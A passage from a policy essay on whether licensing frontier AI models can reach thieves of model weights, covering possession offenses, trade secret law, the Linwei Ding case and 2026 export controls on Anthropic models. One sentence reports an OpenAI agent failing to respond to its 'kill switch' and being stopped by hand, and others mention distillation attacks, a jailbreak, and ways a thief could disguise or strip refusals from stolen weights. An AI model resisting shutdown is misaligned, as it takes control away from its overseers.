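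Others object to the thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, yet beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls licensing alone insufficient, especially if it covers only efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", as Altman proposed. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, says that nobody can enforce a block on models above a capability threshold until someone works out how to measure capability. He also suspects American developers of wanting barriers against cheaper Chinese competitors.

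Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, But What About the Government?* raises a concern about state power, warning that the executive branch can already impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without much justification. In October 2026, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* noted that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so even which models it covers was unclear. Guha and colleagues caution that lawyers may propose rules that are technically impossible to follow.

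All of these complaints would stand even if nobody ever stole a model. A thief would not apply for a license even if the regulator were scrupulous and its thresholds perfectly clear, so answering the charge of regulatory capture does not address theft.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that licensing is unenforceable and also that it stifles competition. Both claims can be true if honest firms obey the rules and criminals don't, which is the situation the objection describes. The claims would conflict if nobody obeyed the rules.

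Licensing can raise criminals' share of a model's holders without raising their number. Suppose that fifty firms and two criminal groups would run a certain model without a licensing requirement, and that the requirement reduces the fifty firms to ten. The two criminal groups then make up about 17 percent of the holders instead of about 4 percent. This makes the world more dangerous only if the other forty firms would have used the model to protect people. Howard thinks they would have, because most people are not malicious and defenders need good tools. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, made a similar argument for open-weight models in a July 2026 letter reported by CBS News.

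### Five questions about reach

"Licensing can't reach thieves" could mean several things, because a rule can fail to reach someone for different reasons. Five questions separate them:

1. Does the wording of the rule cover the holder?
2. Does the state have jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the person or what they did?
3. Can investigators find the holder?
4. Can the state enforce a penalty?
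5. Does the rule act on the holder through someone else?

A rule reaches a holder directly only if the answers to questions 1 to 4 are all yes. Question 5 is independent of the others because a rule can reach someone indirectly, through a person or company they depend on, even when it doesn't cover them and no court could punish them.

It is easy to misjudge whom a law covers from its wording. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that Senator Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops AI superintelligence. "Anyone" covers criminal gangs as well as companies, but a gang that copied a finished model and ran it would have a decent argument that it had developed nothing. Under Anthropic's own draft bill, which the same article describes, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a laboratory's release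 of a model, so only laboratories would have reason to fear it.

Thieves are also harder to find and penalize than the firms that licensing plans are designed for. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving models much as aircraft are certified, covers four enforcement problems, all of them offenses by AI developers: training a model in secret, faking test results, neglecting security and releasing a model without approval.

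Salvador considers secret training the easiest of the four to prevent, because few data centers can handle a frontier training run and those that can had to be reported to the federal government. That requirement ended when Biden's executive order was revoked. Restoring it would do little to expose a thief, who doesn't need a training run.

The table shows how the five questions apply to seven cases, assuming an American law that requires a license to train or release a frontier model and makes protecting the weights a condition of the license. The last person in the table has no copy of the weights and uses the model on the developer's servers without permission.

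| Who | Does the wording cover them? | Jurisdiction? | Can investigators find them? | Can the state enforce a penalty? | Through whom can the rule act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Departing employee who takes a copy | Not for keeping or running it; yes for releasing it | Yes, while in the US | Often, because few people had access | Yes, while in the US | The employer, which must control access |
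| Criminal group | Not for private use; perhaps for selling access | Depends on where its members are | Sometimes, usually late | Only against members or money within reach | The developer it robs; a cloud provider it rents from |
| Foreign intelligence service | No | Very little in practice | Perhaps, through intelligence work | Hardly ever | The developer it robs |
| Foreign AI company | Not for private use; perhaps for selling to Americans | Partly, if it does business in the US | The company, yes; the stolen file, with difficulty | Against its American business and assets | The developer it robs; American suppliers and cloud providers |
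| Person who downloads a leaked file | Not for running it; perhaps for posting it again | Yes, if in the US | Some of them | Yes, one person at a time | The developer, before the leak; websites, if the law covers them |
| Cloud provider that unknowingly hosts a copy | Only if the law also covers data centers | Yes, for American providers | Yes, though finding the copy is harder | Yes, but it is hard to justify if the provider couldn't have known | The provider is itself the route to its customer |
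| Unauthorized user of the developer's servers | No | Depends on where they are | The account, usually; the person, sometimes | The developer can close the account | The developer, which can be required to monitor use |

The objection applies best to the foreign intelligence service. The rule doesn't cover it, and American courts are unlikely to gain custody of its officers. The rule can affect it only through the developer, and only until the service has the weights on its own computers.

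The objection applies poorly to a departing employee who steals model weights. American police can find the employee and American courts can impose a penalty, so the employee escapes the licensing law only because of how it is worded.

Some foreign companies can be identified but not bound by an American license. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, warned that AI companies in China were distilling American models. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. A training license could cover a distiller whose training run was big enough, but American officials lack authority over a company training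 a model in China.

The distillers, however, had to get the outputs of closed models from the developers' servers, as does anyone else who uses these models there without permission. A license can require the developer to watch for such use and cut it off, as Anthropic did with the accounts it banned in 2026. The offender may never be taken to court but does lose access to the model, which is most of what a safety regulator wants. A developer can't cut off someone who has a copy of the weights.

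A criminal group may consist of a few careful people, but thousands of less careful people might download a leaked model from a public website. Investigators could trace some of them through the website's records, but prosecuting them one by one would take years, and each new copy of the model would work as well as the first.

The state can find and fine cloud providers, even though most of the proposals would not require them to apply for a license, and both criminals and foreign companies may need their computers. Gomes suggests that providers should be liable if they fail to check their customers carefully enough. That seems fairer than punishing them for every file a customer hides, and it gives the state a way to reach customers it couldn't otherwise find.

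### What the replies dispute

Defenders of licensing have several answers to the objection, which dispute different parts of it.

The most common answer is that (1), (2) and (3) are true but (4) does not follow. The objection assumes that a rule affects only the people it binds. But a license that requires the developer to guard its weights may stop a thief whom the license does not bind. This is why Smith wanted security terms at every stage, against foreign states, hackers and disloyal insiders. Salvador adds that criminals might not attempt a large theft if they knew that the government had inspected the developer's defenses. That is speculation, and it depends on the inspections being good.

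Skeptics can reply that security always fails eventually. Misha Joshi of the software company Red Hat told Business Standard that she doubted anything would be enough, because attackers "will find a way". She may be right, but a rule that prevented four thefts out of five would still hinder thieves. The disagreement is about how many attempts good security would stop, and whether a single success by a capable thief would do most of the damage anyway.

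Premise (3), that the stolen copy does what the licensed model does, is too strong. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and on the computing power used to run it. The same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, which costs money. A thief with a few rented chips would therefore have a weaker system than the developer's customers do, at least for long and difficult work. But the thief's copy might be more useful than the licensed product for some kinds of misuse, because the thief can remove its refusals and nobody monitors its use.

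Under premise (2), the thief is hidden or abroad, and these cases call for different answers. A hidden criminal in Ohio is within the government's authority but has to be found, perhaps through the company whose computers they rent. A well-known company in Shanghai is easy to find, but the United States may or may not be able to put pressure on it through its customers, suppliers or money. The objection is strongest when the thief is both hidden and abroad, or works for a foreign government.

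Claim (4), that the people a license misses are the most dangerous holders, is also not obvious. Bengio and colleagues had found no documented theft of weights by the end of 2025, while some of the most serious incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, came from OpenAI, an easily identified company to which a licensing law would apply in full. Tom's Hardware reports that in one case an OpenAI agent failed to respond to its "kill switch", and someone had to stop it by hand. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies at the frontier would still need rules of their own even if dangerous models had spread widely. A stolen frontier model might still do more harm than any of these incidents.

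The burden on everyone else depends on who has to apply for a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten American companies at the frontier. A licensing requirement limited to them would impose nothing directly on a start-up or a university, though those companies' customers might have to wait longer for a model.

Whether premise (1) is true depends on what "binds" means. If it means that the rule makes people comply, the premise is nearly a truism, since a rule changes the behavior only of people who obey it or can be made to. If it means that the rule gives people a legal duty, the premise is false, because a licensing law bans the unlicensed activity for everyone, and Congress could extend that ban to keeping a stolen copy. The extension would fill the only gap in the law's reach over the departing employee, but it would not make it any easier to bring a foreign intelligence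 service before an American court.

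## Making it a crime to hold stolen weights

Premise (1) of the objection, that licensing binds only people who apply or can be made to, does not hold for several existing licensing systems. An American laboratory must register with the federal government to keep anthrax bacteria, and anyone who keeps them without registering commits a crime. This includes a thief and anyone who gets the bacteria from the thief.

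A ban on holding stolen weights would be a *possession offense*, a crime of having something without permission, regardless of who took it or how the holder got it. Federal law has possession offenses for dangerous germs, nuclear material, stolen explosives and stolen guns. It has none specifically for model weights, although trade secret law covers some people who might hold a stolen model.

### Possession offenses in other licensing systems

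The rules on germs come closest to a license to possess. The Federal Select Agent Program controls a list of germs and toxins, known as select agents, that could seriously endanger public health. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, a person who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove theft or intent to harm. The maximum is ten years for "restricted" people, who include fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and anyone acting for a government that sponsors terrorism. Giving a select agent to someone is also a crime if the giver knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the recipient is unregistered.

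A 1990 law made it a crime to possess a germ for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. That offense still exists, but the prosecutor has to prove what the holder intended to do with the germ. A U.S. Congress report traces the newer offenses to the aftermath of September 11, 2001, when the Patriot Act barred restricted people from having select agents. In 2002, Congress made it a crime for anyone else to have them without registering. For that offense, the prosecutor has to prove only that the person knowingly had the agent and was not registered, though the wording leaves some room to argue about whether the person must also know that the agent is on the select agent list.

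Federal explosives law makes it a crime to knowingly receive or transport explosives without a license or permit. It is also a crime for anyone, licensed or not, to possess explosives that they know or have "reasonable cause to believe" were stolen. A jury can therefore convict a buyer who ignored obvious signs of theft, such as a mining company's name on the crate. Congress added possession to this second offense in 1996, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1441*. Federal gun law contains a nearly identical offense for stolen firearms.

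The main U.S. criminal provision on nuclear material is narrower. The prosecutor has to prove that someone intentionally possessed the material without lawful authority, and that the possession caused serious harm or occurred in circumstances likely to cause it. Until Congress dropped the requirement in 1996, the prosecutor also had to prove that the holder knew about the dangerous circumstances. The Atomic Energy Act separately bars anyone from possessing plutonium or enriched uranium without a license.

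| System | Who commits the offense | What they must know | Maximum prison term | When a lawful holder must report a theft or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Select agents | Anyone without registration | That they have the agent | 5 years; 10 for restricted people | Immediately on discovery |
| Nuclear material | Anyone without lawful authority, if it does serious harm or is likely to | That they have the material | 20 years; life if they knowingly cause a death | Within an hour of discovery, for plutonium or enriched uranium |
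| Stolen explosives | Anyone | That somebody stole them, or good reason to think so | 10 years | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Stolen firearms | Anyone | That somebody stole them, or good reason to think so | 10 years | Within 48 hours of discovery, for licensed dealers |

The duty in the last column falls on people the state already knows, and it helps the police deal with everyone else. Once a dealer has reported the serial numbers of missing guns, an officer who finds one years later can tell that it is stolen. Without the report, the officer might have no reason to suspect the person carrying it.

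So premise (1) is false of any licensing system that bans possession for everyone except license holders.

### What is different about a file

The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for reporting a theft, counted from its discovery. A quarry owner who counts the dynamite will notice a missing crate, but a developer learns that somebody has copied its weights only if it catches the copying in progress or finds traces of it in its logs. Otherwise the 72 hours never start.

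Germs, like model weights, can be stolen without the original going missing. A dishonest technician can take a few cells from a tube, leave the tube in the freezer and grow as many more as they like. The Select Agent Program can't rely on counting tubes alone, so it also screens the people who have access. A developer would have to screen the people with access to its weights too.

Objects are also easier to find than files. Nuclear material gives off radiation, which border detectors can often pick up. Plastic explosives used to be hard to detect, and terrorists used them to destroy two airliners in 1988 and 1989. Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to add a detection agent, a chemical that makes the explosive easier to find. The U.S. Code now makes it a crime to possess plastic explosive without one, apart from some old military and police stock.

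A developer could put a hidden mark in its weights, but the mark would only help investigators identify a copy they had already found. An encrypted copy looks like any other large encrypted file. Running the model takes chips and electricity, but many lawful businesses use those too.

Seizing a hard drive that holds stolen weights, unlike seizing a stolen gun, may not undo the theft, because other copies may exist. It may still stop that holder and show where the file came from. But most of the benefit of making possession a crime would have to come from deterring people who fear punishment and from giving police a reason to act before anyone misuses the model.

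### Existing crimes that cover a stolen model

Someone who breaks into a developer's network and copies the weights violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The same conduct can also break trade secret laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* points out. The hacking law concerns access to computers, so a person who only buys the file afterward has not broken it. The law may not cover some insiders either, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person entitled to open a file does not violate the act by opening it for a forbidden purpose.

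Trade secret law goes further, making it a crime under the U.S. Code to receive, buy or possess a trade secret knowing it was stolen. A trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. The weights of a closed model ought to qualify, so the law can already apply to someone who knowingly holds stolen weights but had no part in the theft.

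Prosecutors must prove more than possession. For theft of trade secrets, which carries up to 10 years in prison, the defendant must have intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and must have intended or known that the offense would injure the owner. For economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years, the defendant must have intended or known that the offense would benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents.

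These conditions fit a rival company well. The maximum fine for an organization can be three times what the secret was worth to it, including the research costs it avoided. If a company stole a model that cost $200 million to develop, the fine could reach $600 million.

Trade secret laws work poorly against other holders of stolen weights. A terrorist group that wants a model's help with a weapon may have no economic purpose. If someone posts stolen weights on the internet and thousands of people download them, the information may soon stop being secret, and later downloaders can argue that they never possessed a trade secret. A developer that guarded its weights carelessly may never have had a trade secret, which would help defendants in the cases where the theft was easiest.

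Another question is whether the law covers models that a company never sells. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied code from the bank's high-speed trading system shortly before he left for a new employer. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012 because the law then covered only secrets connected with products made for commerce, and the bank had built the system for its own use. Congress amended the law within the year, the Congressional Research Service (2014) reports. The offense now extends to secrets about a product or service that a company uses, or intends to use, in trade across state or national borders, even if the company never sells it.

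The amendment matters for AI because developers use some of their strongest models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. It should cover a model that writes code for the company's products, but it is more doubtful that it covers an experimental model the company has no plans to use.

The court also cleared Aleynikov of transporting stolen property, because he had taken no physical object and Goldman had never lost the use of its code. Most thefts of weights would likewise involve no physical object and leave the developer able to use the weights.

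### The case of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors have used both trade secret offenses against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. He did not take a model, though his case is often cited as a theft of AI secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes files about Google's specialized chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models.

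Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The government counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages. He copied files for nearly a year, from May 2022, while he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned. Nobody could take terabytes of weights through a notes application, but an employee with the right access might have other routes.

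In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

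By then Ding had long since finished copying. Judge Chhabria did not accept that plans Ding made in the autumn proved what he had intended in April. The prosecutors answered that the December download was part of one continuing crime, but Chhabria told them they had not presented that download to the jury as a theft.

Copying a file is over quickly, but possession continues for as long as the holder keeps it, so a possession charge could rely on evidence of intent from any part of that period. The espionage offense includes possession, and a case focused on what Ding still had in late 2023 might have gone better for prosecutors, although the judge also doubted the link to the government itself. His plans would not have mattered under an offense like the one for select agents.

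Ding's main defense wouldn't help against a possession charge either. His lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). This was a reasonable argument about intent, but it failed on the trade secret counts. Someone caught with an unregistered select agent could truthfully say the same and still be guilty.

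On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The maximum was ten years on each count. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge went above it because that range did not reflect how serious the conduct was. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him calling Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The defense had asked for three months of home confinement.

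A year in prison may not deter someone who expects to make a fortune from a stolen model. But one prison sentence is limited evidence, because a judge might well treat the theft of a complete model as more serious.

Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He was in California, where a court could try him, but prosecutors have a harder time with defendants abroad. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against China's state-owned Pangang Group (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*).

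### Proving that a suspect's model is the stolen one

Any prosecution for holding stolen weights would need proof that the suspect's file is the developer's model or was derived from it. This is easiest to prove when investigators have the file. An unaltered copy matches the developer's model in every number. If the thief has trained it further, most of the numbers will have changed a little, but the two files will still closely resemble each other. A close match across billions of numbers is not a coincidence, because training normally starts from random numbers, and two companies that train separately end up with unrelated weights even if they use the same architecture.

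A careful thief can disguise stolen weights. The thief can reorder some internal parts of a model without affecting its outputs, which defeats a simple number-by-number comparison. Rounding the weights changes nearly all of them but leaves the model almost as capable. An expert who knows the original can usually undo the reordering, and rounded weights are still close to the original ones. Heavy further training makes the comparison harder, but it also uses up more of the money the thief hoped to save by stealing the model.

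The comparison also requires the developer to provide its own weights. A court would probably want an independent expert to make the comparison on the developer's premises, because sending a frontier model to a laboratory or to the defendant's lawyers would create another copy to guard.

Investigators often will not have the file and may know only that a company or website offers a model that behaves suspiciously like someone else's. They can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers statistically, or check whether the suspect model gives a secret response that the developer trained into the original. These tests are weaker evidence. A distilled model can look like a stolen one, and two lawful models may resemble each other because both companies started from the same open-weight model. Further training can change the answers and may erase the secret response.

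Even a low rate of false matches matters if investigators test many services. Suppose a test wrongly matches one unrelated model in a hundred, and investigators run it on 1,000 online services, one of which uses the stolen model. They will get about ten false matches along with the true one. A match may justify a closer look at each of the eleven services, or a search warrant where there is other evidence, but nobody should be imprisoned on the basis of a match alone.

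Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the holder knew the weights were stolen, since someone who downloads a file with a false name may not know where it came from. The standard used for explosives, "reasonable cause to believe", would be easier for prosecutors to meet than a requirement of actual knowledge. It would also put more innocent people at risk, because far more people download models from unfamiliar sources than buy explosives that way.

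### Whether weights are speech

A ban on possessing a file, unlike a ban on possessing anthrax, raises a First Amendment question, because the amendment protects the publication of information and courts have sometimes treated software as information.

The leading dispute began when Daniel Bernstein, an academic, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In the 1990s the government classed such software with weapons, so he needed an export license to publish it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how he challenged the license requirement as a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops speech before it happens, and how a district court agreed that his code was speech. They read the later appeal ruling as excluding object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people don't normally read. This slightly overstates the ruling, because the judges ruled for Bernstein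 on source code, the form programmers read, and left object code undecided. The appeal court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case and never issued another, so the ruling is not binding.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They argue that weights work like object code. A researcher can read an algorithm and learn from it, but no one reads billions of numbers to find out what their author thinks.

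Weights have some claim to protection as speech, since researchers study them to learn how models work and a developer that publishes them is sharing a scientific result. But protection would not rule out regulation. Courts have considered how far software acts as a tool, and the government has more room to regulate what a program does than what it tells people. Mark and Scher think that even if weights were protected, a requirement to get approval before release could survive as an administrative restraint with proper procedures. They are more worried about rules that would classify AI research as secret, which a court would presume to be unconstitutional.

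An offense limited to stolen weights is easier to defend than either of these, because it would not stop anyone from publishing their own work. It is harder to defend when applied to someone who later received the weights but had no part in the theft. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had played no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. Someone who reposted leaked weights might try the same defense, but it would be weak, because the public can learn that a developer lost control of a model, and what the model can do, without receiving a working copy.

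If the offense also covered models that their developers chose to publish, it would make criminals of people who had downloaded the files lawfully, and the free-speech argument against it would be much stronger.

### Adding the offense to a licensing law

None of the licensing proposals since 2023 described earlier makes it a crime to possess weights without permission. The closest the federal government has come is a reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights and how they were protecting them. The order covered companies that could be expected to report, and it is no longer in force. LawAI considers the existing laws on biological weapons and select agents less promising than several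 others as a basis for AI oversight, and it thinks a robust licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Creating a new crime would certainly require legislation.

The table compares what existing law covers with what an offense modeled on the select agent rules would cover, assuming the holder is in the United States.

| Holder | Hacking law | Theft of trade secrets | Offense modeled on the select agent rules |
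| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker who copies the weights | Yes | Yes, if the aim is economic | Yes |
| Employee who copies weights they are entitled to open | Probably not | Yes, if the aim is economic | Yes |
| Buyer who knows about the theft | No | Yes, if the aim is economic | Yes |
| Terrorist group that wants help with a weapon | Only if it did the hacking | Doubtful | Yes |
| Person who downloads the weights after a public leak | No | Doubtful, because the secret is out | Yes, if they know what the file is |

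The cases in the last two rows are the strongest reason for a new offense. The buyer and the dishonest employee already risk prison, so a new offense would mainly simplify their trials.

Congress would have to decide when an altered copy still counts as stolen weights. The smallpox law covers any derivative of the main smallpox virus that shares more than 85 percent of its gene sequence with either that virus or the milder strain. A similar rule that counted identical numbers would not work for weights, because rounding changes almost all of them. Congress could instead cover any model made by modifying the original weights, and leave the proof to experts. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover distilled models as well as altered ones. Copying that here would be unwise, because it would make distillation a possession crime and allow the prosecution of people who had never touched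 a stolen file.

The list of covered models would need regular updates too. Congress originally tied part of the select agent offense to specific numbered sections of the regulations, and in 2019 it had to rewrite the provision to refer to the whole part that contains the list. AI models change far faster than germs, so a list that named each model would soon be out of date. A general test based on computing power might leave people unable to tell whether a file on their computer was illegal.

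Some people would need permission to hold a stolen copy. The developer's investigators and the police may have to download a leaked file to confirm what it is, and independent researchers may have to download it for testing. The smallpox law exempts work done under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and an AI law could let the licensing agency exempt people in a similar way.

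Finally, if a law were passed after a leak, many people would already have the weights. When Congress banned unmarked plastic explosives in 1996, it gave existing owners 120 days to report what they had and allowed most private holders three years before possession became a crime. Three years would be far too long for a dangerous model, but a few weeks would let people who had downloaded the weights carelessly delete them and avoid prosecution. Prosecutors could then pursue those who had decided to keep their copies.

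## Foreign holders: export licenses, jurisdiction and sanctions

An offense modeled on the select agent rules would make it a crime for nearly anyone in the United States to knowingly keep stolen weights. But many likely thieves are abroad, and premise (2) of the objection is that the state can't force them to obey. The United States already licenses dealings with foreigners through export controls, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these controls to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers within hours.

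### How an export license works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. According to LawAI, it keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that require a license to export, either to any country or only to certain ones. An item can be a machine, a program or data. The exporter tells BIS who will receive the item and for what purpose, and BIS can refuse the license.

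The duty falls on the sender because the sender is usually the only party BIS can punish. BIS can fine an American manufacturer or take away its right to export, but it can do little to a customer abroad except tell American firms to stop supplying that customer. That threat works on an airline that will need spare parts for its engines, but a model's weights keep working without the developer's help.

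Under the *deemed export* rule, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. A Texas firm needs the same license to let a visiting Indian engineer read controlled designs as it would to email them to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees.

BIS can control items that are not on its list by notifying a company in an "is informed" letter that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation normally required for new regulations. LawAI gives the example of an August 2022 letter to Nvidia that required a license for sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The export regulations generally don't cover software that its owner has published for anyone to use, so they leave out open-weight models.

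### When the export was a theft

A hacker who copies weights from a server in Oregon to one in another country has exported them, but the developer ordinarily hasn't, because it sent nothing. If the weights needed an export license, the hacker has broken export law as well as the laws on hacking and trade secrets. A willful export violation carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for theft of trade secrets, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the thief intended anyone to profit.

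Export law also covers some people who receive stolen items. The regulations forbid anyone to buy, store or use an item they know was exported illegally, and BIS applies its rules to items of American origin wherever they go. If weights required a license, a company in Shanghai would violate American law just by storing a copy it knew was stolen. This is the closest existing law comes to a possession offense for holders abroad.

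But the company in Shanghai won't ask BIS for a license, and BIS can't search its servers. If a thief posted the weights on a public website, people who downloaded them could also argue that the exception for published software applied, even though the owner never agreed to publish them.

An export license does little to prevent the theft either, because it mainly covers disclosures that the developer chooses to make. A company that never shares its weights with a foreigner has no reason to apply, so BIS never asks how well it guards them. A developer that did need a license would have to track which foreign nationals, including employees, could open the weights, and that might expose some careless arrangements.

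### The weights rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule mostly about chips that also added the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more to the control list. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a license, and BIS would have presumed against granting one for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. But companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could have moved their weights to most other places without applying each time.

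The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved.

BIS also claimed authority over some weights trained abroad, if the developer had used advanced chips covered by American controls. A foreign laboratory with no American staff or servers could have needed BIS's permission to send its own model to another country, but it would have had a reason to obey only if it wanted more chips.

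Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration said the rule burdened American companies and had damaged relations with the countries it placed in a lower tier. The United States therefore never enforced its only general license requirement for frontier weights, and officials had to improvise when they wanted to restrict a model a year later.

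### The directive of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for frontier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

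Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company would need an individual export license before sharing either of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with any foreign national anywhere. Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

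According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered the company's own foreign employees. It gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak. The company said that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

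Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. Transformer infers that officials wanted to stop the release for everyone, including Americans, and used export law because it was available. This inference about motive is consistent with what the official said.

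Commerce then relaxed the order in stages. It first lifted the license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Customers got the models back on July 1.

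OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government, saying the government had requested this. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June 2 order called for, but did not publish it.

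### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute in Washington, argues that the government now decides when companies may release frontier models and who gets early access, which amounts to de facto licensing. It says a program is voluntary "in name only" if the administration punishes a company for refusing. Transformer also calls this a licensing regime, but the worst kind, because the government acts after release, without a testing process or an agreed threshold.

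Loveless (2026), an export attorney, sets out a reading more favorable to the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and a frontier model with military uses is the kind of thing they exist for. If officials feared that a jailbreak would give foreigners dangerous abilities, it was cautious to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. On this view, Commerce was enforcing an old licensing system rather than creating a new one.

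It is unsettled whether export law covers what Anthropic's customers do. The Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a provider has "exported" anything when someone sends a prompt to a model and gets back text but never the weights. BIS has in the past treated renting out computing power over the internet as a service that needs no export license. Export law covers the weights themselves more clearly, since anyone who sends the file abroad has plainly exported it.

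If a license is permission to do what is otherwise forbidden, Anthropic needed one for those 18 days, because Commerce had forbidden an activity and could make exceptions for particular recipients. OpenAI did not legally need a license, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor, and it waited for approval. The rest of the industry had no rule to consult. A general licensing system tells firms in advance which models need approval and how to apply, and the administration had publicly done neither.

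I would call it a power to stop particular companies. It most resembles licensing for the companies the government is watching. The distinction matters to developers because they can't plan around a secret standard. It matters less to anyone worried about theft, because a published standard would constrain a thief no more than a secret letter would.

The directive took effect within hours because one known company ran every lawful copy of the models on servers it controlled. If somebody had stolen the weights of Mythos 5 in May, Lutnick's letter would still have taken the model away from Anthropic's customers, including American security teams, while the thief went on using it. Premise (4), that a license misses the most dangerous holders and burdens everyone else, would have been literally true for 18 days.

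### Jurisdiction over people abroad

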